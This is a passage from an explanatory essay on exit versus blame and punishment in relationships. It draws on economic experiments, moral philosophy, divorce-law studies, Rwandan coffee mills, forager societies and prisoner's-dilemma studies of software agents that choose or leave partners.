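In this market's successful relationships, firms paid generously and workers worked hard from the beginning, without a trust-building phase. One reason may be that a worker who lost his job might not find another, so starting again was already unattractive. Another may be that some workers simply repaid a good wage with good work.

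In *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2012), the same economists created a market with more jobs than workers. A worker who shirked could easily find another firm to hire him, so by Shapiro and Stiglitz's argument, effort should have collapsed. Lasting relationships became less common, but the market performed about as well as the one with unemployment.

Firms kept their best workers by paying them more than the going rate. All firms in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model end up offering the same wage, but in the experiment a worker could earn more by proving himself to a particular firm. If he shirked and left, he could find another job immediately, but the new firm had no reason to pay him as much.

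## Can leaving replace blame and punishment?

The firms in Brown, Falk and Fehr's market could drop a lazy worker without telling him why. People who blame or punish a cheat usually want more than this. They want to protect themselves and deter him, but they may also want to teach him to behave better or repair the relationship. Sometimes they want to make clear that he broke a rule, or warn others about him.

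Leaving can protect Ana and sometimes deter Ben, and in the simulations by Graser and colleagues it worked better than defecting in return. But Ana's leaving doesn't make Ben's next partner any safer, whereas a prison sentence protects everyone outside the prison while it lasts. Leaving without explanation also probably wouldn't teach Ben anything or repair anything.

### Is leaving already a kind of blame?

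Philosophers disagree about what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their accounts into four groups, which identify blame with a judgment, an emotion, a desire or intention, or whatever serves a certain function.

T. M. Scanlon's account of blame in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) is the one that comes closest to leaving. In his definitions, quoted in *Personal relationships and blame* (2018), an action is blameworthy if it shows something about a person's attitudes that impairs the relations others can have with him. To blame him is to judge that he has acted in this way and to take your relationship with him to have changed accordingly.

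In Scanlon's example, your friend Joe makes a cruel joke about you behind your back. You might stop confiding in him or end the friendship. Either would count as blame, even if you never told him why and never felt angry.

In this view, Ana blames Ben if she leaves because he cheated her, but not if she leaves for a better offer, although Ben may not be able to tell why she left. She can also blame him without leaving, for example by asking for payment in advance.

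Scanlon's account also suggests what is wrong with never blaming anyone. If Ana acts as though nothing Ben does could damage their relationship, she treats him like a small child. If she thinks he has damaged it but that she has no right to treat him differently, she demeans herself. This gives her a reason to treat him differently even if she would earn just as much by carrying on.

The account works less well for people we have no dealings with. Someone can blame a dead grandfather for gambling away the family farm, but they have nothing left to withdraw from him. Pamela Hieronymi's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, handles this case more easily. She thinks blame can simply be the judgment that someone has shown ill will, and that this judgment has force because we care what others think of our intentions. If Hieronymi is right, Ana's leaving has the force of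 blame only if Ben knows why she left and cares what she thinks of him.

### Protest needs a listener

R. Jay Wallace treats blame mainly as an emotion, such as resentment. In *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, he argues that blame within a valued relationship puts a wrong on the agenda for the people involved to deal with. Leaving silently takes it off the agenda. If you stop calling Joe, he may think you are busy. He can't explain himself or apologise, and he may make the same kind of joke about somebody else. Close friends arguably owe each other at least the chance to make amends.

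Angela Smith, another philosopher, sees blame as a way to protest how someone has treated us and to seek some acknowledgment that it was wrong. Ana can protest privately, but neither Ben nor anyone else will acknowledge a complaint they haven't heard.

Someone who leaves a bad partner can also blame them by explaining why, as an employee does when he resigns and names the fraud in his letter. The merchant guilds did this when they announced a boycott and demanded compensation. Explaining may take little effort, but a worker who needs a reference or fears his employer may have good reason to keep quiet.

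Leaving quietly has one moral advantage. Wallace warns that blame gives people power over each other that they can easily abuse. Someone who leaves without a word can't keep reminding her partner of his guilt to get her way.

Derk Pereboom has a more basic objection to blame as people usually understand it, because he doubts that we control our actions in the way required to deserve suffering for them. He still defends responses to wrongdoing that protect people, help the wrongdoer improve, or lead to reconciliation. He compares locking up a dangerous criminal to quarantining someone who carries a serious disease, which we can justify without thinking the patient deserves it.

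Protective exit fits this view well. Ana only has to believe that she is better off without Ben, not that he deserves to lose her. But Pereboom also supports moral protest, because a wrongdoer is unlikely to reform or reconcile with his victim if nobody confronts him.

### What a fine can teach

Martin and Cushman expected people who punish and people who leave to pay attention to different things. Someone deciding whether to leave needs to know how her partner will behave next time, and his intentions predict that better than his luck does. Someone who punishes may be trying to change her partner's behavior. Punishing him can then be useful even after an accident, because he may not know that he is doing harm.

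In their experiment, one player, the roller, divided $4 by rolling one of two dice. The selfish die gave him all the money two times in three and split it evenly otherwise. The fair die had the opposite odds. The other player, the responder, decided in advance how to respond to each combination of die and result.

Some responders could add up to $2 to the roller's payoff or take up to $2 away, at no cost to themselves. The experimenters carried out the decision only one time in twelve. Other responders could instead switch to a new roller for the next round.

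| | Responder could add or take money | Responder could change partner |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the choice of die | 14 of 31 | 24 of 31 |
| Responded to the result | 14 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| Responded to neither | 12 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Rollers who chose the selfish die | 23 of 28 | 13 of 27 |

People who could leave mostly ignored bad luck, while people who could take money punished it about as often as they punished bad intentions. The difference is clear only among responders who reacted to the die or the result, where 74% of those who could take money reacted to the result, compared with 29% of those who could leave. Some responders took both into account. Among all responders, the difference could be due to chance, although it became clearer when Martin and Cushman added the rollers' answers about what they would have done as responders. Nine of the twelve people who reacted to neither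 the die nor the result gave the roller $2 every time.

Punishing bad luck made little sense as a lesson here, because a roller who had picked the fair die had already made the kindest choice available. Martin and Cushman suggest that the urge to punish harm evolved because punishment usually taught people something, and that the urge persists even where punishment can't teach. A punisher who checked whether the lesson was working might also give up on a partner who refused to learn. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and some responders may just have disliked getting nothing while the roller got $4. Earlier work by Cushman and others found that people do punish out of this dislike, but that it doesn't explain all their punishment of bad results.

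Choosing the fair die cost a roller 67 cents on average. Even a responder who always rewarded the fair die with $2 and fined the selfish one $2 could change the roller's average payoff by only 33 cents, so it isn't surprising that most rollers were selfish. A roller whose partner could leave lost no money if the partner did so, because the roller could play the next round with someone else. Yet about half of these rollers chose the fair die.

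Martin and Cushman think people may mind rejection more than a small fine. They also mention that small fines and rewards may instead make people less willing to be fair for its own sake. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Do punished cheats reform?

If people punish cheats to make them behave better, they should want to keep dealing with the cheats they punish. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, tested this in two experiments with 212 students in California, whose partners were in fact simulated by a computer. In the second experiment, a student could split 100 points evenly or pass them to her partner, which doubled them. An honest partner returned 100 of the 200 points, while a cheat returned only 25. The student could then spend 15 points to take 165 from the cheat. Afterwards they swapped roles, and the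 partner always passed the points to the student.

Students in this experiment punished 64% of the cheats. When a cheat then trusted a student who had punished them, the student cooperated about as often as with partners who had been honest from the start. Students who had not punished the cheating were far more likely to cheat in return. Krasnow and colleagues interpret punishment as a way to bargain for better treatment from a partner worth keeping, which people don't bother to do once they have given up on the partner.

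But these students couldn't leave, and they knew of no third round in which the same partner could treat them better in return. They may also have cooperated out of fear. A student who had just taken 165 points from her partner had good reason to expect him to do the same to her. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* raises this possibility and reports results that fit it better.

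That experiment had 1,039 participants in the United States and Japan, who again played with simulated partners. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* found that 44% of those whose partner cheated them paid to take points from that partner. Among people who could change partners, those who paid more to punish were slightly more likely to want to leave. One would expect the opposite if they were bargaining with someone they meant to keep.

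The program also fined participants half the time when they returned less than half of what their partner's trust had produced. When their turn came to risk points on the same partner, those it had fined risked an average of 40, compared with 54 for those it had spared. About 45% of those it fined took points from the partner in return.

Fines also drove people away, especially people who had behaved reasonably well. Among participants who returned 40%, which left both players better off and with nearly equal totals, 73% of those who were fined wanted a new partner, compared with 33% of those who weren't. A fine made no clear difference among people who had returned so little that their partner lost by trusting them. The points were imaginary money, so people might react differently to losing real money.

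Pat Barclay and Nichola Raihani's *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2016) directly compared leaving with punishing. People cooperated more when they could leave a bad partner than when they couldn't. They could also pay to harm a cheat or withdraw from him for a single round, and harming him produced no more cooperation than withdrawing. With the payoffs of the running example and a *q* of 0.9, Ben would lose about 1.8 if Ana withdrew for one round, slightly less than the 2 he gains by cheating. He would lose about 3.4 if she withdrew for two rounds, so she could deter him without leaving for good or imposing a fine.

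In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) review many such experiments and doubt that punishment often reforms cheats. Groups whose members can punish each other tend to cooperate more, but in several studies people may just have been matching what the others contributed. In games between two players, a cheat is more likely to start cooperating if his partner has just cooperated, and punishing him doesn't make it any more likely. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) found the same when they paired strong players with weak ones in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*.

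These fines were small and came from an equal or a partner with somewhat more power, and the person fined could often hit back. A severe or certain penalty might still work, such as a court taking everything Ben gained by cheating. But Ana is unlikely to lose much by leaving Ben instead of fining him, at least if her aim is to improve his behaviour.

### What do other people learn?

Upholding a rule for everyone might still justify punishment, but Krasnow and colleagues doubt that people punish for this purpose. The students in their study were no more likely to punish a partner who cheated them if that partner also had a record of cheating others. They used a partner's record with others to decide whom to trust, but ignored it when they knew how the partner had treated them.

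Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, found more evidence of a shared rule. In their experiments, people punished defectors more when most partners cooperated. When most partners defected, people seldom punished the few who cooperated, so they weren't merely enforcing whatever the majority did. This is compatible with people punishing mainly on their own behalf, because they may still base their idea of fair treatment on a rule that others share.

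Onlookers learn very little about any rule from a departure. If three partners leave Ben in a month, other traders may suspect that he cheats, drives a hard bargain or has been unlucky. In the society of strangers, where they can't see who has left whom, they learn nothing. Ana has to tell them, and if she does, they can avoid Ben without anyone having punished him.

Punishing a cheat in public could also show that the punisher is trustworthy. If so, people who want others to choose them as partners should compete to punish more. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022) tested this in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* and found that people who punished on someone else's behalf didn't compete in this way.

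### When the best critics leave first

Leaving may also remove the people who would have complained, as Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's products get worse, its customers can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Managers can see from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what it is. They can learn that from complaints, but complaining takes effort and may not work, so customers who can easily go elsewhere often don't bother.

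Hirschman was puzzled that the Nigerian railways were losing long-distance freight to lorries, since rail should have had the advantage on such journeys. He argued that competition from lorries made the railways less likely to improve, because the customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and the government covered the railways' losses.

Suppose Ben's cloth gets worse, so Ana loses 1 a round, and she expects to need cloth for another ten rounds. Complaining has a 30% chance of success, but it would take time and cause ill feeling, which she counts as a loss of 2. If she has no other supplier, complaining is worthwhile because her expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1.

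Now suppose another supplier's cloth would recover half of her loss. She would gain 5 by leaving at once. If she complained first and left only if that failed, she would gain 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 − 2, or 4.5, so she leaves without complaining. If the other supplier could recover only a fifth of her loss, she would gain 2 by leaving at once and 2.4 by complaining first, so she complains. Ben is therefore more likely to find out what is wrong with his cloth when the other supplier would recover less of her loss.

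The calculation holds the chance of success fixed, but a customer who can't leave may be ignored. In the game Clark, Golder and Golder describe, the government ignored complaints from citizens who couldn't leave. Being able to leave makes a complaint more likely to be taken seriously, but also less necessary. Complaints probably work best when leaving is possible but hard enough that people try complaining first. Hirschman thought loyalty could have the same effect, because people attached to a firm or a party put up with more before they leave.

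The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would probably have complained most effectively. Their departure may leave the remaining customers worse off, even though everyone who left made a sensible choice. The players that Graser and colleagues simulated couldn't complain, so the results can't show what is lost when complaints stop.

People seem to punish their partners less when they think leaving is easy. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, participants who thought that people around them could easily find new partners paid less to punish and returned more to those who trusted them. But Americans thought new partners were easier to find than the Japanese did, and on average they punished more and returned less, so individual beliefs don't explain the difference between the two countries.

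### Leaving after an accident

Responders in the two-dice game knew which die the roller had picked, but Ana may know only that Ben's cargo hasn't arrived. If the responders who could leave had seen only the result and left whenever it was selfish, about a third of the rollers they left would have been people who picked the fair die.

Erin Kelly's *What Is an Excuse?* (2018) treats excuses as signs that fairness limits how far we should blame a wrongdoer, and that compassion may be appropriate. Whether to leave a partner is a separate question. Ana doesn't have to blame Ben for a shipwreck, but she may reasonably stop trading with him if his ships keep sinking.

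Accidents do a lot of harm in a society where people rely on leaving. In the running example with a *q* of 0.9 and two rounds of trust-building, suppose an honest player's attempt to cooperate fails one time in twenty. His partner can't tell this from cheating. If partners always part after an apparent defection, their cooperation lasts about 5.3 rounds on average instead of 10, and the average payoff falls from 2.62 a round to 2.35.

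Nobody in this society cheats on purpose, so partners who part after an apparent defection are always making a mistake. Each loses about 2.9 by parting, and both would prefer to carry on. But if everyone forgave every missing cargo, Ben could keep the goods and blame the weather. Forgiving only the first missing cargo wouldn't solve the problem, because he could then cheat once in each partnership.

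Partners could forgive some apparent defections. Leaving after seven in ten of them is just enough to deter cheating with these numbers, but it raises the average payoff only to 2.41. If partners forgave much more often, cheating would earn more than cooperating.

Ben can do more for the partnership by making amends. Suppose that anyone who fails to cooperate with a cooperating partner pays that partner 3, and that the partnership ends if he doesn't. Ana got 0, so the payment gives her what she would have got from an ordinary round. Ben keeps 2 of his 5, less than he would have got by cooperating, so he has no reason to cheat deliberately. Nobody can force him to pay, but if he refused, he would lose about 3.3 in future payoffs from cooperation. The average payoff is then about 2.58, almost as high as without accidents.

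In Kletzer and Wright's model, a borrower who defaults pays to resume dealing with her lender for much the same reason. Leaving does less harm to honest partners when people leave only if a partner refuses to put things right. But Ben has to be able to afford the payment, and Ana has to tell him that something went wrong before she leaves.

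## What has easier exit done in marriages, markets and small societies?

Until about 1970, a wife in most American states who wanted a divorce needed either her husband's consent or proof in court that he was at fault. In 1969 California's governor, Ronald Reagan, signed a law that let either spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. Many other states did the same over the next two decades. Because states changed their laws at different times, economists can compare those where leaving had become easier with those where it hadn't.

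Under the old laws a wife could leave, but she couldn't claim a share of the couple's property or remarry. The new laws, which allowed what economists call unilateral divorce, therefore made leaving a better option for her.

### How a divorce law can change a marriage that lasts

Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to a wife if her husband treats her well and 4 if he is violent. Walking out without a divorce is worth 2, so she stays even if he keeps hitting her. If a new law makes leaving worth 5, she will go unless he improves enough to make staying worth at least 5. A husband who would rather keep her than carry on as before will then be less violent, even though the couple don't divorce. If the law raised the value of leaving only to 3, she would still stay and he would have no reason to change.

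Not all economists think marriages work this way. In some models, a couple who can't agree stay unhappily married, and divorce law doesn't affect how unhappy they are. In others, husband and wife want the same things and have nothing to bargain over. Gary Becker started from the Coase theorem, which implies that easier divorce shouldn't lead to more divorces. If spouses can bargain freely, a wife who gains more from leaving than her husband loses will pay him to agree when the law requires his consent, and leave without paying when it doesn't, so the law changes only who has to pay whom. But spouses are unlikely to bargain freely when one of them uses force to settle disputes.

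Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), tested these ideas on 37 changes in divorce law, in 36 states and Washington, DC. They compared these places with the other 14 states, which either already had unilateral divorce or never adopted it. Female suicide fell by 8 to 10% on average over the twenty years after a reform, and by 16 to 19% in the long run. The law is more likely to have been the cause because suicide rates in the reforming states had not been diverging from the others beforehand, and because the fall came mostly among women aged 25 to 65, with no effect on teenage girls. Suicide among men showed no clear change.

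To measure domestic violence, Stevenson and Wolfers used household surveys from 1976 and 1985 that asked couples how they had dealt with conflict over the past year. The share of couples in which the husband had been violent fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The gap of about 4.3 points is roughly a third of the average rate of 11.7%. Severe violence by wives also fell.

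These surveys are weaker evidence than the suicide figures. By 1976, 31 of the 37 places had already changed their laws, so the first survey doesn't show what marriages in those 31 places were like before the change. Both surveys also covered only couples who lived together. A fall in violence could therefore mean that husbands behaved better or that the wives of violent men had left.

Divorce alone probably can't explain the fall in violence. It rose only slightly and for less than ten years, and the reforms reduced the number of married people by 1 to 2% in the first decade. Even if all the missing marriages had been violent, their absence would have lowered the rate of violence in the remaining marriages by less than 2 percentage points. Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that violence also fell within marriages that continued, as one would expect if the threat to leave had become believable.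 They accept that people may have chosen their spouses more carefully, which would also have reduced violence over time.

Murders of women by their husbands or partners fell by about 10%, but Stevenson and Wolfers are less sure of this result because the decline may have begun before the laws changed. The drop was also no longer statistically clear when they compared it with the trend in other murders.

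### Where easier divorce didn't help

Spain allowed unilateral divorce and abolished a compulsory year of separation. Brassiolo's *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law* (2016) compared married couples with unmarried ones, for whom leaving had become no easier. Conflict between spouses fell by 27 to 36%. Both groups lived in the same country over the same years, which strengthens the comparison, but it could mislead if unmarried couples were changing for reasons that did not affect married ones.

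Studies of Mexico, by contrast, found no decline in partner violence after divorce became easier. Mexico City introduced unilateral divorce in 2008, and most states followed. Garcia-Ramos (2021), in *Divorce laws and intimate partner violence*, found that men's violence against their partners did not change at first, then rose by 3.7 percentage points. The University of Passau, where she worked, describes this as a 21% increase six to eight years after the reform. Hoehn-Velasco and Silverio-Murillo, in *Do Spouses Negotiate in the Shadow of the Law* (2019), found no decline in partner violence and no effect on suicide or homicide.

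Calabresi (2024), in *Don't Leave Me Alone*, used newer data and a method that allows for different effects in different states, and found a smaller rise. Five to nine years after a reform, physical violence was up by 7.2%, or about 0.7 percentage points from a starting rate of 9.7%. After nine years, the effect on physical violence was no longer detectable. Other kinds of violence didn't clearly change.

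The increase came mainly from women who stayed married. It appeared among those who had primary or secondary schooling, lived in towns, or had no indigenous background. These women could probably have managed better on their own than most, so a simple theory of bargaining would predict the opposite.

Calabresi considers two explanations. A husband may use violence to stop his wife from leaving, which he has more reason to do once she can, or because he resents her independence. The reforms also affected married women's employment and their say in household decisions, especially among women with better alternatives, so the data fit both explanations and can't separate them.

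### When leaving is dangerous

A small change to the earlier example illustrates the first explanation. Under the new law, leaving is worth 5 to the wife and staying is worth 4. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her husband will attack her if she leaves, which would make her 20 worse off. Leaving is then worth only 3, so she stays. The new law gives him a reason to start frightening her, because under the old law leaving was worth only 2 and she would have stayed anyway.

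In this marriage the husband who does wrong can also punish his wife, while she can only leave. Leaving protects her only if he can't reach her afterwards. If he might, her threat to leave may also fail to deter him, because he knows she is afraid to go.

Fear could keep women from using the old divorce laws too. A wife whose husband beat her could seek a fault-based divorce, but she had to prove the beatings in court, and Stevenson and Wolfers think many victims feared what their husbands might do during the trial. The studies of divorce law include little about violence after a couple has parted. Calabresi points out that the hopeful argument for easier divorce depends on the assumption that a violent man stops, or at least becomes less violent, once his partner has gone.

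Laws against domestic violence may therefore do something that divorce laws can't. Sanin finds that they protect women in violent marriages, and suggests that they may do so partly by enabling women to divorce. This matters most if a man is violent because he can't control himself. Threatening to leave won't change his behavior, so his wife needs to be able to protect herself by leaving, and to leave safely.

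Many people stay in bad relationships for financial reasons, even when they aren't afraid to leave. *The Economic Consequences of Divorce and Separation in Colombia* (Guarín and Ham Gonzalez, 2026) reports that men's household income per person rises by about 40% after a separation, while women's falls by 20% in cities and by nearly 45% in the countryside. These are averages for all separations, and a woman whose partner had controlled all the money might do worse.

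Children make leaving harder. *The Effect of Separation on Poverty and Employment* (2025) reports that in Australia, separation raises the risk of poverty for women with preschool children by 19.9 percentage points in the first year. A mother may also fear losing her children. Calabresi cites a study by Corradini and Buccione, which found that a change in Egypt's divorce law reduced abuse of married women whose children were young enough for the mother to have custody. This may be because a threat to leave is more believable from a woman who can take her children with her.

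An abuser can also cut his partner off from her friends and family, the people most likely to notice the violence and the people she could have stayed with if she left. In the terms of the earlier example, this lowers the value of leaving even if he never threatens her.

A person who leaves a spouse may still be stuck in the legal marriage. Calvo, Iyigun and Lafortune (2025), in *Trapped in Purgatory*, show that American women who separated without divorcing have been worse off than those who divorced. Unilateral divorce laws reduced separation and increased divorce, particularly among women with little education. For these women, the reform may have done less to make leaving easier than to improve their situation after they left.

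Easier divorce also affects people who had no say in it. Shourian and Ghosh find that Americans who were ten or younger when unilateral divorce became legal were 0.18 percentage points more likely to suffer partner violence as adults. The effect is small, and it would not show up in a comparison of husbands and wives.

### One more coffee mill

In the American reforms, the person who gained an exit was often the victim. A new exit can also go to someone who might cheat, as it did with coffee farmers in Rwanda when more mills opened near them.

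Farmers have to get ripe coffee cherries to a mill within hours, before they start to rot. The alternative is to process them at home with rocks and drying mats, which produces worse coffee that sells for less. Many farmers and mills help each other through the year under informal agreements. The mill supplies fertiliser or loans before the harvest, the farmer delivers cherries on credit during it, and the mill helps with other expenses afterwards. No court would enforce these agreements, so a farmer can take the loan and sell his cherries elsewhere, and a mill can take the cherries and not pay.

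Suppose a farmer owes a mill 20 for fertiliser, and the mill will deduct the debt from his payment at harvest. If he sells to another mill, he keeps the 20 but loses the first mill's help for good. That help makes him 10 better off each season, and he values each season at three quarters of the one before. The future help is then worth 30 to him, more than the 20 he would keep, so he repays.

Now a second mill opens nearby, and a farmer without any agreement can earn 4 a season more than before. The first mill's help is now worth only 6 a season more than this alternative, or 18 in total, so he would do better to cheat. The first mill foresees this and stops lending. He ends up with 4 a season instead of 10 only because his alternative improved. Ana's attractive outside option had the same effect on her partnership with Ben.

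Macchiavello and Morjaria (2020), in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain*, surveyed Rwandan coffee mills and farmers in 2012 and found fewer informal agreements where a mill had more competitors within 10 kilometres. This correlation doesn't show that competition was the cause, because new mills might have opened where existing ones treated farmers badly, or something about an area might have both attracted mills and made agreements harder to keep.

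Macchiavello and Morjaria got around the problem with an old, unused plan for siting mills. In the early 2000s, when Rwanda had only a handful of mills, engineers and agronomists worked out what makes a good site for one. They couldn't apply their criteria because the geographical data didn't exist, so mills opened in all sorts of places. The two researchers assembled the data themselves and used the criteria to score every square kilometre of the country.

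Suppose the land within 5 kilometres of two mills is equally suitable for a mill, but between 5 and 10 kilometres away, one has plenty of good sites and the other has hardly any. The first will probably face more competitors, for reasons unrelated to how its manager gets on with farmers. Comparing such mills isolates the effect of competition, as long as the more distant sites affect the mill only by attracting competitors.

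That condition would fail if, for example, good sites tended to be near towns where farmers could find other work. Macchiavello and Morjaria found no link between the scores and farmers' access to jobs, markets or financial services. Their results also held when they left roads and the density of coffee trees out of the scores. These checks make the condition more believable, although no check can prove it.

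One additional competitor for a coffee mill reduced an index of informal agreements between mills and farmers by 0.28 standard deviations. Help before, during and after the harvest fell by nearly the same amount. Mills processed fewer coffee cherries, received them less regularly and had higher costs. Farmers sold less coffee to mills of any kind, got no better price for it and processed more at home. Their revenue from coffee fell by about 8%.

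Farmers who lived closer to a competing mill had weaker agreements, even after Macchiavello and Morjaria controlled for the number of competitors. This fits the idea that an easier alternative tempts farmers to default. But agreements also weakened when the extra competition came from mills too far away for the farmer to use. Those mills took business from his own mill, which then had less to gain from keeping its promises. So farmers' ability to leave explains only part of the damage.

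The average mill in the study already had six competitors, so the results show the effect of adding one more and don't suggest that farmers would be better off with a monopoly. VoxDev's *The dangers of emerging-market competition* extends the warning to other markets that depend on informal agreements. The warning may apply less where only one side can cheat. Macchiavello and Morjaria mention Ghani and Reed's study of Sierra Leone, where suppliers seem to have competed by offering buyers more credit after a new ice manufacturer arrived.

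### Moving camp

The anthropologist Frank Marlowe asked the Hadza, who are mobile foragers, what they do about someone in camp who is lazy or stingy. The most common answer was "we move away from them". The Hadza dislike confrontation and settle most conflicts by moving, much like Aktipis's Walk Away players.

In *Reciprocity* (2012), Guala uses this and other fieldwork to question what punishment experiments show. In many experiments, people pay to take money from cheats even when they will never meet them again. Guala accepts that this reveals something about how people feel, but he disputes the claim that the same kind of punishment, in which the punisher also loses something, holds real societies together. He sees no evidence of this in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists have studied.

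He thinks laboratory experiments make punishment look too easy. In them, punishment is often the only way to show disapproval, and the person punished usually doesn't know who did it and can't retaliate. In the few experiments that allowed revenge, people avenged about a quarter of the punishments, and the gain in cooperation disappeared. In a camp without police, revenge can start a feud. Foragers instead gossip, mock, avoid people or leave, and they lose little by doing so.

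Polly Wiessner made the most systematic attempt to count episodes of punishment, among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. She estimated that 8% of 171 cases had bad consequences for the punishers. Only 2% involved physical confrontation, and nobody was seriously injured. None of the cases that went badly for the punishers was about sharing food or shirking.

Wiessner and Guala draw different conclusions from these figures. Wiessner cautiously supports the theory that people punish others even when they lose by it, because she counts a broken friendship or the loss of a group member as harm to the punisher. Guala doesn't count these, and he estimates that punishers lose almost nothing materially. They disagree partly about definitions, but the disagreement matters for exit. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe, expelling a strong hunter left less meat for everyone. If losing a companion counts as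 harm, leaving isn't always as harmless as Guala assumes.

Defenders of costly punishment can also reply that people in one experiment punished more as the 50 rounds went on, so the behaviour isn't just a beginner's mistake. They could argue that an effective threat seldom has to be carried out, so fieldworkers would see little punishment even if everyone feared it. Guala admits that the records are mostly anecdotes and that he can't rule the theory out. The evidence for his own side is limited too. The Hadza's answer shows that they use exit to protect themselves, but nobody has measured whether lazy people work harder for fear that the others will move.

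How easily people can move also depends on how they live. The Yanomamö of the Amazon grow food in gardens, and a family that leaves its village has to abandon its garden and rely on its hosts for several months. Guala notes that a reputation for fierceness seems to matter more among gardening peoples than among mobile hunters, who can split up when they quarrel. That fits the idea that people fight more when they can't easily leave, though he calls the evidence only suggestive.

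The best-described case in Guala's article mixes exit with punishment. Colin Turnbull lived with a band of Mbuti, who hunt in the forests of central Congo by driving animals into a long line of nets. One day a man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal to flee. The others insulted and laughed at him. When he claimed he deserved a better place because he was a chief, another headman quietly invited him to leave.

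Cephu gave in because his three or four families were too few to hunt on their own. He apologised, and the others took all his meat, down to what was in his wife's cooking pot. This punished Cephu at no loss to the rest of the band, who ate the meat. Later that evening someone brought him food and he joined the feast. His clan eventually left and joined another group of Mbuti hunters, so being told to go was a serious threat only while he had nowhere else to hunt.

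## What happens when software agents can leave?

People leave or stay with their partners partly out of resentment, fear or attachment. Software agents have none of these motives unless someone builds them in, and a researcher can decide exactly what information an agent has and what it loses by leaving.

In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (c. 1995), Mor and Rosenschein imagined two programs searching the internet for articles on the same subject. The programs agree to swap what they find by sending each other packets at the same time. Sending an empty packet costs $1, sending a useful one costs $2, and receiving a useful one is worth $3. Each program therefore gains $1 if both send useful packets and loses $1 if both send empty ones. If only one cheats by sending an empty packet, it gains $2 and its partner loses $2.

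### A deadline and slow computers

The programs run for a fixed time, which both know. A known last round normally destroys cooperation from the start, but Mor and Rosenschein show that cooperation can survive if computing takes time. In their model, every comparison a program makes takes at least one tick of the clock, and an exchange fails if either program isn't ready. Grim trigger needs only one comparison per tick, to check what the partner did. A program written to defect at the last tick also has to check how many ticks are left. That extra check makes it miss an exchange, and its partner then defects for the rest of the game.

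This protection works only if the machines are too slow to count every exchange. A program that could keep an exact count would cheat at the end, and cooperation would unravel again.

Mor and Rosenschein then let the programs change partners. Either program can leave at any tick, and from time to time the computer randomly pairs those without partners. If all the programs have unlimited computing power and leaving gives a lower payoff than mutual defection, mutual defection throughout is still the only equilibrium. A program that leaves a cheat only finds another partner that has calculated that cheating gives a higher payoff. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe could use expulsion despite a known last round, but its members lost nothing by expelling a cheat, while a program here loses a little by leaving.

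Leaving helps when the programs compute slowly and some programs in the pool are cooperative. A cooperative program never stalls or defects first. If Ana's program has always cooperated and its partner stalls, the partner isn't cooperative, but a random new one might be. Mor and Rosenschein prove that leaving is then worthwhile on average if a new partner is available immediately, a condition they admit is unrealistic.

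They give the name Opt-for-Tat to the rule of cooperating and leaving anyone who doesn't. Suppose that a new partner is cooperative with probability *p*, and that finding one takes *r* ticks on average. Compared with having a cooperative partner all along, a program that follows the rule can expect to lose no more than

[(*r* + 1)*c* − *l*] / *p*.

In the article-swapping example, *c* is 1 and *l* is −2. If one partner in four is cooperative and finding a partner takes two ticks, the loss is $20 however long the programs run. Over 1,000 ticks, a program therefore earns an average of at least $980 out of a possible $1,000.

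The wait for a new partner can also deter cheating. A cheat gets *g* once and then nothing for *r* ticks, while an honest program gets *c* in each of those *r* + 1 ticks. A program gains by cheating only if *g* is greater than (*r* + 1)*c*. (This inequality is reversed in the paper's proof.) In the example, any wait longer than one tick is enough to deter cheating. The wait for a new job keeps workers honest in the same way in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model.

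Mor and Rosenschein advise designers to put some cooperative programs into the pool and tell users they are there. Users should split information into small packets and leave when one fails to arrive. Small packets limit what a cheat can take, just as small first orders limit what a new customer can take. But agents that leave this readily can all end up alone. This happened in some populations of agents that didn't tolerate defection in the simulations Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues describe in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*.

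### Programs that learn whom to play with

Later researchers let programs find their own rules by trial and error. In a method called Q-learning, an agent estimates how much each action will earn in each situation and revises its estimates after each round. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. In the experiments described here, each agent learns only from its own payoffs.

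In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) had software agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent chose a partner every round after seeing every other agent's last move. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents soon learned to defect. Agents that could choose also learned to defect at first, and after about 2,500 training episodes they were choosing partners who had just cooperated and exploiting them. But cooperators now played more often than defectors, and some agents began to learn tit-for-tat. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters were cooperative.

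These agents could avoid picking a defector, but they couldn't refuse to play if a defector picked them. An agent could retaliate only by defecting, and other agents then saw a defection on its record and picked it less often. During part of the training, the agents that always cooperated earned the most, because others did the retaliating.

The result also depended on how often agents tried something at random. When they experimented more, they reached cooperation sooner but cooperated less in the end, and when they experimented too little, they never reached it.

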